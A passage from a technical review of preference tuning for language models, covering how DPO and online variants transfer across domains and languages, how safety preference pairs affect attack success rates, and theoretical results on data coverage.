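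Two other fixed-data methods did worse on news than DPO. Llama scored 51.1% with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad. With odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which has no reference model, it scored 35.3%, slightly below its score with supervised training alone. The choice among fixed-data methods therefore mattered more on news than the choice between DPO and the two online methods. The published scores have no error bars, and each test covers only one direction of transfer.

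### Engineering training and cooking questions

For the question-answering test, the models trained on answers from Reddit's AskEngineers forum. GPT-5-nano then compared their answers to new questions with answers Reddit users had preferred. After DPO, Llama won 60.7% of comparisons on engineering questions and 61.5% on questions from the AskCulinary forum, while OLMo won 60.3% and 57.5%. Karouzos and colleagues describe this task as largely unaffected by the change of domain.

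For Llama, DPO had hardly any effect to transfer. The untrained model already won 61.4% of the time on cooking, and the supervised stage accounted for its whole gain on engineering. For OLMo, the small gap between the two final scores does not show a loss that occurred during DPO. After supervised training on engineering answers, DPO on engineering pairs lowered its cooking score from 64.4% to 57.5%, while its engineering score fell by only 1 point. When the supervised stage included cooking answers, DPO on engineering pairs lowered the cooking score by 8 or 9 points. These drops are better evidence of harm from a change of domain than anything in the summarisation test.

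Training can also change how a model answers in ways that win rates don't show. One user asked why cooks put chopped celery, carrots and onions under a roasting turkey, and whether the vegetables stopped the dripping fat from smoking. The untrained Llama's answer was that they flavour the gravy. The answer from the model trained on engineering pairs was that they keep the bird from sticking and protect its underside from burning, and that fat on a bare pan can smoke, flare up and start a fire. A model whose supervised stage had included cooking answers gave an answer about stock, herbs and gravy instead.

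Karouzos and colleagues call the engineering answer an epistemic mismatch, meaning it is logically sound but breaks the forum's conventions. To measure such mismatches, they told the judge to reward a professional culinary manner and penalise needless engineering jargon. The engineering-trained DPO model's score on cooking questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

However, a model fine-tuned only on cooking answers lost almost as much under the new instructions, falling from 64.9% to 61.5%. That drop can't come from engineering training, so the new judge must partly be penalising something else. The turkey answer is also a debatable example of failure, since the user had asked about smoke. The human reference answer recommended roasting potatoes under the bird and didn't address the question.

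### Adding data from the target domain

Karouzos and colleagues found that the training data affected transfer more than the choice of method did. The table shows win rates for models whose final training stage was DPO. Dashes mark combinations without a reported result.

| Supervised data | Preference pairs | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 | 40.7 | 41.7 |
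| Reddit and news mixed | Reddit | 87.7 | 68.5 | 87.8 | 66.9 |
| News | Reddit | 67.8 | 56.8 | 91.0 | 60.4 |
| News, then Reddit | Reddit | 91.9 | 65.6 | – | – |
| Synthetic Reddit | Synthetic Reddit | 90.5 | 62.9 | – | – |
| Synthetic news | Synthetic news | 95.8 | 78.5 | 80.2 | 72.3 |

Mixing news summaries into the supervised stage raised Llama's news score after DPO by 10 points and lowered its Reddit score by only 2. After the same supervised stage, DPO scored higher on news than GRPO (60.7%) and PPO (58.1%). With OLMo, DPO led GRPO by 11 points and PPO by 24.

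Supervised training on news alone prepared Llama for DPO less well than training on the mixture. Adding a supervised stage on Reddit between the news stage and DPO raised the news score from 56.8% to 65.6%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the extra stage brings the model back to the kind of text in the preference pairs before DPO begins. It would also give DPO a reference model that assigns higher probability to the paired summaries.

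The order of the supervised stages had a large effect. Without any preference training, Llama won 56.4% of comparisons on news when trained on news and then Reddit, but only 35.2% when trained on Reddit and then news. The researchers attribute the lower score to the loss of summarising skills learned from Reddit. But a model trained on news alone scored 54.9%, so it is unclear why training on Reddit first would lower the score so much. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on this result.

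The highest news scores came from synthetic pairs, which the researchers call pseudo-labels. A much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three summaries of each news article. Each summary became the chosen answer in a pair, with the dataset's human summary as the rejected one, so no judge had to compare them. Training on a tenth of these pairs worked almost as well as training on the full set, with a news score of 77.1% compared with 78.5%.

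Karouzos and colleagues made synthetic pairs for Reddit posts in the same way to test whether the benefit came from the larger model's skill or from the news articles. Training on these pairs instead of the human-ranked Reddit pairs raised Llama's news score by 4.8 points. Switching to synthetic news pairs added another 15.6 points, so the domain of the prompts accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain.

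These scores overstate the improvement a reader would notice. The test counts how often a model's summaries beat human ones, and the synthetic pairs label human summaries as the losers. In a sample of the pairs, GPT-5-nano, the judge used in the test, preferred the larger model's summary to the human one 96.5% of the time. A model that copies the larger model's style will therefore score well, whether or not people would agree with the judge. Karouzos and colleagues compared the judge with people only on question answering. There, the judge and people agreed 62% to 80% of the time, and people agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time.

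DPO contributed little here. On news, Llama scored 83.4% after supervised training alone on the larger model's summaries. Adding DPO lowered that score by 4.9 points, but raised OLMo's by 1.7. On cooking questions, where synthetic pairs also gave Llama its highest scores, adding DPO slightly lowered both models' results.

### The loss of variety

Synthetic pairs also made the summaries more alike. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how much they differed in meaning, as one minus the average cosine similarity of their embeddings. The result was 0.46 after supervised training on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit pairs and 0.07 after DPO on synthetic news pairs. Supervised training on the synthetic summaries also gave 0.07, so the drop to that level came from the larger model's text, not from DPO.

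*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* had earlier found a similar trade-off: RLHF generalised better than supervised training but reduced the variety of outputs. Online training did not reliably prevent this loss of variety in the Reddit runs. Diversity was 0.35 after GRPO but 0.21 after PPO, slightly lower than after DPO. With synthetic pairs, both online methods kept more variety than DPO, at 0.25 and 0.22.

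It is more worrying when summaries of unrelated articles resemble each other than when sixteen summaries of one article do, since good summaries of the same article have to report the same facts. The Llama model trained on synthetic pairs began its summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football refereeing with "The article discusses", and then described what the author argued or recommended. About 10% of its summaries followed this template, almost the same share as in the larger model's own output, compared with 0.2% of human summaries. The model trained on Reddit pairs kept a different tone for each of the three articles. A judge that sees one summary at a time can't detect this repetition, although people who read many summaries would notice it.

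### Comparing whole preference datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five published preference datasets by running DPO on each with the same settings and testing the resulting models on 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO and ORPO (a dataset named after the training method) cover a wide range of tasks, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming. The table shows results for two of the eight models, both of which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. HumanEval tests programming and ARC-Challenge tests school science.

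| DPO dataset | Llama, all 14 | Llama, HumanEval | Llama, ARC | Qwen, all 14 | Qwen, HumanEval | Qwen, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 57.9 | 55.0 | 56.6 | 72.7 | 59.2 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 67.2 | 57.9 | 59.6 | 80.5 | 60.3 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 64.6 | 56.9 | 58.5 | 78.7 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 61.6 | 56.9 | 58.4 | 76.1 | 60.3 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 59.6 |
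| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 58.1 | 84.5 | 59.6 |

Training on code alone raised the programming scores of both Llama and Qwen by about 12 points. It lowered Llama's science score by almost 10 points and its scores on two tests of common sense by 6 to 7, but Qwen's science score didn't fall. The same narrow dataset can therefore harm unrelated abilities much more in one model than in another. Llama and OLMo also reacted differently to the same Reddit pairs.

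A language model labelled the prompts in each dataset by task and quality. Requests for information made up 51% of HelpSteer and 49% of UltraFeedback, but 38% of TuluDPO and 37% of ORPO. Mathematics made up 29% of ORPO and 17% of TuluDPO. In most of the datasets, the model rated more than 75% of the prompts as good or excellent, but it rated 35% of HelpSteer's as average or worse. HelpSteer is also smaller than the other datasets, and the comparison didn't use the same number of pairs from each, so HelpSteer's weak results may be due as much to size as to quality.

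Djuhera and colleagues also scored every answer with a separate reward model. In all the datasets except Code-Preference-Pairs, the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They argue that misordered pairs are common and harm training. The reward model makes mistakes too, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the original label was wrong. Geng and colleagues found no harm from training on labels that differed from GPT-4o's about a fifth of the time.

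The researchers used these annotations to assemble UltraMix, which takes well-written prompts from all five datasets and keeps pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. They report that they needed to filter on both prompt quality and reward. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gives better results on key benchmarks. This is good evidence that some pairs in the larger datasets contribute little, but weaker evidence about transfer to new tasks, because the researchers designed the mixture after seeing how the five datasets performed on the same benchmarks.

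### Safety pairs and superficial cues

A dataset that works well for general tasks can still be a poor choice for safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs in seven ways from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts and used them to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They gave each model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. A cruder keyword test counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The table gives the average success rates over the six models, in per cent.

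| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | GPT-4o rating | Keyword test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's preferred answer | Model's own | 56.5 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o's answer | Model's own | 53.8 | 77.3 |
| Larger model's answer | Model's own | 54.8 | 85.0 |
| Best from six similar models | Worst from the same six | 28.3 | 63.2 |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22.2 | 36.3 |
| Dataset's preferred answer | Dataset's rejected answer | 25.7 | 73.7 |
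| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14.3 | 54.2 |

A reward model picked the answers that the table calls best and worst. By GPT-4o's ratings, each of the six models was safest when trained only on its own answers. Training on pairs that compared GPT-4o's answers with the model's own led to almost four times as many successful attacks.

Wang and colleagues believe that the models learned to recognise who had written an answer rather than what made it safe. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen and rejected answers nearly perfectly. With the model's own answers, the loss fell slowly and the classifier made more mistakes. Across models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the answers were moderately easy to separate. The researchers suggest that answers that are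 harder to separate provide too weak a signal, while easier ones let the model reduce its loss without learning what makes an answer safe.

They then tested three superficial cues the models might have learned. Matching the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers lowered one model's attack success rate from 51% to 49%. Removing stray formatting raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. None of these cues explains the problem, so the idea that the models learned some superficial feature is still only inferred from how easily the chosen and rejected answers can be separated.

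It is at least as plausible that DPO trained the models not to give their own refusals. All six models had gone through supervised training on safety data before DPO, so some of their own answers were presumably good refusals. In the three least safe datasets, the model's own answer was always the rejected one, even when it was safer than the chosen one. When a reward model instead chose the best and worst answers from all 11 models, including GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell to 22.2%. But that change corrected the labels and also made authorship a less reliable cue, so the two explanations are hard to separate. A direct test would remove the pairs in which the model's own answer was safer and keep GPT-4o's answers as chosen in the rest.

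The keyword test also gives a different ranking: training on answers from 11 models produced the lowest success rate. GPT-4o's ratings are the better measure, since a reply can be harmless without containing a stock phrase, but the advantage of training on a model's own answers depends on using those ratings. The seven kinds of data gave similar averages on general benchmarks, although Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU after training on GPT-4o's answers and 43% after training on its own.

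Other evidence shows that models trained with DPO can learn a shortcut when the data contain one. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 multiple-choice questions whose prompts included a cue that always pointed to the right answer. When tested with misleading cues, the model gave the misleading option the highest score 80.9% of the time at a beta of 0.05 and 61.9% of the time at 0.1. The test measured the model's immediate preference among the answer letters, not the answers it would have reached after reasoning. Because the cue was in the prompt, the result shows that correctly labelled pairs can teach a shortcut, but not that Wang and colleagues' models learned one.

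The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes related problems with refusals written by people. It compares two kinds of safety pair, both with the model's ordinary reply as the rejected answer. When the chosen answer was a refusal written by a person, DPO made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. Neither problem appeared when the model wrote the refusal itself, guided by a system prompt. The report notes that the human refusals were very improbable under the model, so training had to change it a lot. LLM-jp-4's developers also use the model's own answers, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, and keep a safety pair only if the better answer scores above 3 out of 5, which excludes pairs in which both answers are dangerous.

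Even well-made safety pairs may not prepare a model for a new kind of harm. In their third test, Karouzos and colleagues trained on pairs about cybercrime and measured the share of replies that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag as unsafe. DPO without a supervised stage raised OLMo's score from 35.9% to 55.2% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 58.1% on violence, so about half of the gain carried over. GRPO raised Llama's score only from 38.4% to 43.9% on cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% on violence, so Llama did poorly even in the training domain.

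Supervised training on synthetic answers about violence worked far better, with OLMo reaching 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence. Adding DPO on the matching synthetic pairs lowered these scores to 74.5% and 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept both above 95%. The drop resembles the refusal collapse caused by similar pairs, although these pairs came from different sources and the researchers didn't trace the cause.

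### From English to other languages

Training a model to avoid toxic text in English transfers surprisingly well to other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs. In each pair, the chosen answer was a polite continuation of a text and the rejected answer was a toxic one. They then gave the models provocative openings in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The table shows how often Google's Perspective API rated at least one of the 25 as toxic.

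| Model | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained less than 2% of these models' parameters. Every model became less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to another language model, rose by 13% to 37%. The larger Llama and Aya models also produced more repetitive text.

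Li and colleagues traced the transfer to neurons that all the languages share. In a transformer, each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds $a_j(x)\,v_j$ to the model's internal representation. The activation $a_j(x)$ measures how strongly the neuron responds to the text $x$, and the fixed vector $v_j$ makes certain words more likely. Using English data, they found that 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons were active on toxic prompts and promoted toxic words. Many of these neurons promoted words with related meanings in several languages, and toxic prompts in other languages activated them too. Suppressing all 36 by hand cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

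DPO on English pairs lowered the same activations in every language, which explains how training can affect words that appear in none of the pairs. The token-matching analysis of implicit rewards would not lead us to expect this, because it held internal representations fixed, whereas here DPO changed the components that produce them.

Transfer was weakest for Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. It was stronger where the model represented a sentence and its English translation similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 across languages. Perspective covers only languages with a fair amount of text online, so the study couldn't test the languages where transfer is most likely to fail.

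Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, repeated the test with instruction-tuned models and a wider set of measurements. They evaluated seven models in 20 languages and fine-tuned those that were toxic or biased and could reliably reply in the language of the prompt. DPO reduced toxicity, but supervised training on harmless text didn't. The benefit again carried over from English to other languages. The amount of pretraining text in a language predicted the transfer better than the similarity of translated sentences did.

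Neplenbroek and colleagues also found side effects that toxicity scores alone don't show. After training in English, the models answered in the wrong language more often, and the text they wrote in the right language was of lower quality. In one example, a toxic continuation of a German prompt became harmless but was no longer in German. The researchers scored toxicity only on continuations in the prompt's language, so harmless English text can't have lowered their scores directly. But their measure takes the most toxic of 25 continuations, and discarding some of them would lower it slightly even if the model were no less toxic.

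Refusal of dangerous requests transfers less well across languages than avoidance of toxic words. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found little transfer of refusals from English, even to Chinese. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), DPO lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen-3-8B from 14.0% to 8.9% in Italian and from 22.2% to 15.6% in Bengali. In Swahili it stayed at 94.9%, and in Javanese it rose from 19.7% to 23.2%. *MPO* (2025) similarly reports that several preference methods helped most in languages with plenty of data, such as Chinese and Japanese, or in languages where the model was already fairly safe.

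The transfer from English may fail because the model doesn't recognise that a request is harmful, which it must do before it can refuse. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the internal representations that models use for safety in English. Prompts adapted to the local culture were no better connected than literal translations. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the Swahili result.

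## Collecting new pairs from the model during training

In most experiments described so far, researchers chose all the preference pairs before DPO began. The model's answers changed during training, but nobody judged the new ones. Iterative and online DPO sample answers from the model as it trains and turn them into new pairs.

### The training loop

Both methods repeat four steps:

1. Draw a prompt from a fixed collection and sample two or more answers from the current model.
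2. Ask a labeller which answer is better. The labeller can be a person, another language model, a reward model or a program that checks the result.
3. Pair a better answer with a worse one.
4. Take one or more gradient steps on the DPO loss, then return to the first step.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used the simplest version, in which the model being trained writes two answers and a language model picks one. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the objective as the ordinary DPO loss averaged over answers from the current model, so only the source of the pairs differs from offline DPO.

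The main setting is how often developers refresh the model that writes the answers, by updating it to match the model in training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this by $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes. Online DPO has an $s$ of 1, and offline DPO never refreshes. Iterative DPO usually refreshes only after a full pass through the prompts, and semi-online schedules refresh more often than that. A long interval lets developers generate many answers in parallel, but by its end the model is learning from answers that an older version of itself wrote.

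Implementations also differ in what they do with old pairs. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version that adds each new pair to a growing dataset and trains on all of it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses one that trains only on the latest batch.

### Which model serves as the reference

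The reference model can remain the starting model throughout, or each round can replace it with the latest version. Kim, Yun and colleagues argue for keeping the starting model. The optimum of each round multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so if every round uses the previous optimum as its reference, the factors accumulate. After $K$ rounds the model is

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

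where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This has the same effect as dividing beta by $K$. Suppose two answers' scores differ by 0.1 and beta is 0.1. With a fixed reference, the better answer's odds over the worse one rise by a factor of 2.7, however many rounds there are. With a reference that changes each round, they rise by a factor of 148 after five rounds, and the model eventually writes only its top answer.

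Their experiments support this argument only weakly. They tested REBEL, a related method that fits differences in reward and uses the previous round's model as its reference. REBEL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, a drop within the benchmark's sampling error. A version that corrected for the accumulated reward reached 44.1% in the fifth round.

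Lanchantin and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. With a fixed reference, online DPO tended to collapse into very short answers, and updating the reference together with the answer-writing model prevented this. Early in training, short solutions were more likely to be correct than long ones, and in the unstable runs the model took that pattern to an extreme. The researchers kept the reference fixed for chat prompts. When a program can check the answers, concentrating probability on the correct ones does little harm, which may be why the accumulating factors caused no trouble in mathematics. But that doesn't explain why updating the reference kept the answers from shrinking.

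### What new samples can correct

In the earlier three-answer example, the drifted model wrote an answer from outside the pairs about 90% of the time, and offline DPO could not find out whether that answer was good. Sampling from the drifted model would produce both that answer and a different one 18% of the time with two samples, and 57% of the time with eight. The labeller could then compare them, and if the unseen answer was bad, the next update would lower its probability directly. Online training would usually catch the problem sooner, because the starting model already gave that answer a probability of 20%, so 32% of the first pairs would include it alongside a different answer.

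With fresh sampling, the loss also lowers the probability of mistakes the current model is reasonably likely to make. An old dataset may contain rejected answers that the model would never write. In their online and semi-online runs on mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found that the chosen answers' log-probabilities didn't fall substantially, and that adding a supervised term to prevent a fall brought no benefit.

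However, sampling from the model doesn't always prevent likelihood displacement. In the experiment where safety training made models refuse less, Razin and colleagues had sampled every answer from the model. They trained on only one set of pairs, and another round of sampling would have exposed the harmful replies that had become more probable.

Collecting new answers during training also doesn't add new prompts or subjects. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO on mathematics problems from NuminaMath, on chat prompts from WildChat, or on both. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the chat answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

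| Training prompts | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both mixed | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the model's mathematics score by 12 points, even though every pair came from its own current answers. When chat training followed mathematics training, the score ended below its level before either stage. Mixing chat and mathematics prompts kept almost all of the improvement in mathematics.

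The researchers also conclude that combining the two kinds of training improves chat. The last two rows are weak evidence for this because those runs used 50,000 to 100,000 chat prompts, compared with 1,000 in the chat-only run. The fourth row is better evidence because adding mathematics after the same small chat stage raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9 points. The researchers suggest that the chat benchmarks contain mathematics and coding questions, for which a reward model is a poor guide.

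A new standard of judgement has to come from the labeller. Guo and colleagues showed that changing the labelling model's instructions changes its feedback, so developers can apply a new standard to current answers from the model being trained without collecting a new dataset. But they have to know which standard they want, because those answers contain no information about it.

### Why offline training needs broader coverage

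Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn the idea of coverage into a condition on probabilities. They assume that the answers in the pairs come from the reference model. It has global coverage with constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ if, for every possible model $\pi$, every prompt and every answer,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

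"Every possible model" includes one that always writes the reference model's least likely answer, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least 1 divided by the reference probability of that answer. This makes the constant extremely large for a real language model. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in $10^{30}$, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least about $10^{30}$.

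Local coverage asks for less. The same ratio has to stay below a constant $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$, but only for models within a given KL divergence of the reference. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on answers from the reference model, the two methods fall short of the best possible value of the RLHF objective by at most

$$\text{DPO: } O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad \text{RLHF: } O\big(C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

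RLHF has the smaller constant because its KL penalty also applies to answers outside the pairs. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the RLHF optimum is at most $2R/\beta$ from the reference, whereas offline DPO has no such limit.

Song and colleagues show with a three-answer example that DPO needs global coverage. The reference model never writes the third answer. Suppose the implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both of the other answers. At a beta of 0.1, their probabilities are then $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of what they should be, and the remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to the third answer. The KL divergence from the reference model is therefore infinite, which makes the objective as bad as it can be. The similar theorem by Xu, Fu and colleagues relied on one-sided labels and allowed the reward of the unseen answer to be arbitrarily wrong, whereas this example needs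 only a tiny error on the answers the reference model does write.

The infinite penalty again depends on a reference probability of exactly zero. If the reference gave the third answer a probability of one in a million, that answer would add only about 1.1 to the KL divergence, which lowers the objective by 0.11 at a beta of 0.1. The bound for RLHF isn't tight either. With scores between −1 and 1 and the same beta, the RLHF optimum can multiply an answer's probability by up to $e^{20}$, about 485 million, so $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ can also be very large. We can use the theory to explain why online sampling should help, but not to predict by how much.

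The online methods in this theory are forms of reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the original pairs. Song and colleagues leave online DPO with new labels to later work. They do propose a method between the two, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which trains on fixed pairs but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

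HyPO does not need anyone to label the samples. On Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered its KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. Part of the benefit of sampling during training can therefore come from limiting drift, without new judgements, although PPO still did better than HyPO on the summaries.

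### How coverage can improve during training

In that theory, coverage is a fixed property of the reference model. Kim, Yun and colleagues study how it changes when each round of DPO uses answers from the latest model. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the model after round $k$ and the ideal model, and let $C(r)$ measure how poorly a model at distance $r$ can cover the ideal model's answers. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove that

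$$r_{k+1}^2 \lesssim \frac{c}{n}\, C(r_k)$$

where $n$ is the number of new pairs per round and $c$ depends on the problem. A closer model has better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and brings the model closer still. In the worst case $C(r) = e^{2r}$. The table follows the formula in that case, starting at a distance of 3 with $c/n$ set to 0.005 for illustration.

| Pairs come from the model after | Coverage constant | Distance after training on them |
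|---|---|---|
| Round 0 (the starting model) | 403 | 1.42 |
| Round 1 | 17.1 | 0.29 |
| Round 2 | 1.8 | 0.095 |
| Round 3 | 1.2 | 0.078 |

If all four batches came from the starting model, the same formula would give a distance of 0.71 from the ideal, about nine times as far. Most of the benefit comes in the first few rounds, because after that coverage is almost perfect and only larger batches would help. The researchers suggest collecting more pairs at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

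The first batch has to be large enough for the process to begin. With a tenth as many pairs per round, the formula gives a distance of 4.5 after the first round, more than the initial 3, so it doesn't guarantee any progress. In general, offline DPO needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ pairs to come within a distance $\epsilon$ of the ideal, where $C$ is the coverage constant of the starting model. On-policy DPO needs the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C \ln(R/\epsilon)$, where $R$ is the initial distance. For a reduction in distance from 1 to 0.01, the offline formula multiplies $C$ by 10,000, while the on-policy formula multiplies it by only about 5.

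The proof assumes that the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the ideal model belongs to a simple linear family. It also assumes that the prompts in every round come from the same distribution as the prompts used to measure success. Coverage here refers to answers, not prompts, so the theorem gives no reason to expect better performance in a new domain.

### The comparisons of 2024

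Early experiments, mostly with models that are small by current standards, found that online training usually does better than offline training. Guo and colleagues found that people preferred answers from online versions of DPO and two similar methods over answers from the offline versions about 66% of the time on average.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap. A model replaced human judges and also relabelled the four training datasets. The offline runs trained on these labels with IPO's loss. The online runs used the same loss on fresh answers, and a smaller preference model trained on the same labels compared those answers. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the online models generally won more often. Their peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets. The researchers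 used only the datasets' training prompts, so the results show an advantage on new answers to those prompts but don't show whether it extends to new prompts.

In their most informative test, they saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs as a fixed dataset. Training on them in the original order necessarily reproduced the online result, because each update was identical. Random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. The two runs used the same answers and labels, so the range of answers in the data can't explain the difference. Coverage theories can't explain it either, since they assume that training minimises the loss exactly, in which case order makes no difference. A likely reason is that pairs from late in the run compare answers that the starting model would hardly ever write, so early updates on them do little to improve its current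 answers.

However, this result depended on the loss and the model's size. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO's loss with plain supervised training on the winning answers, the shuffled data worked about as well as the online run. On two of three datasets, the shuffled data came closer to online performance as the models grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. The range of answers may therefore matter more and their order less in the larger models that developers use today.

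Offline training on pairs of answers from the final online model barely improved the starting model, even though those answers were far better than its own. Training worked much better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. Geng and colleagues saw a similar failure when both answers in a pair were much better than their model could write.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when fresh samples are worth collecting. They gave language models artificial goals based on length so that the true reward was known. When the goal was to write as little as possible, which the starting model rarely did, online DPO learned faster and reached a better result than offline DPO and PPO. When the goal was to match the average length in the data, about 203 tokens, all the methods did about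 equally well. Online DPO again did best in a third test, which kept the goal of short answers but skewed the training data towards them.

These results suggest that fresh sampling matters most when the starting model rarely produces good answers, which is often the case after a change of domain or standard. But length is a very simple goal, and a model can shorten its answers gradually. A model that has to learn an unfamiliar style of proof may not be able to improve as gradually.

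### How often to refresh the pairs

Kim, Yun and colleagues later repeated the comparison with better controls, training a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. The on-policy version collected new pairs in each of five rounds, while the offline version made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Both versions used the same labeller and first batch. Over five repetitions of the experiment, the on-policy model improved rapidly, whereas the offline model levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

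They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 75.9 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3 | 76.5 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
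| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8 | 76.8 | 63.5 | 53.6 |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2 | 77.4 | 64.2 | 54.9 |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4 | 77.3 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

On AlpacaEval 2, offline DPO gained 9.3 points and three on-policy rounds gained 13.5. Collecting new pairs therefore helped in this experiment, but most of the improvement did not depend on it. Offline DPO did slightly better than the on-policy rounds on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, so the advantage of new pairs did not extend to every task outside the training prompts.

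Lanchantin and colleagues found a much larger effect. In their offline runs, the starting model wrote all the answers, so the comparison shows the effect of training a model on answers from an increasingly outdated version of itself, not on someone else's writing. Dashes mark intervals without a reported result, and GPT-4o again judged the chat benchmarks.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
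|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
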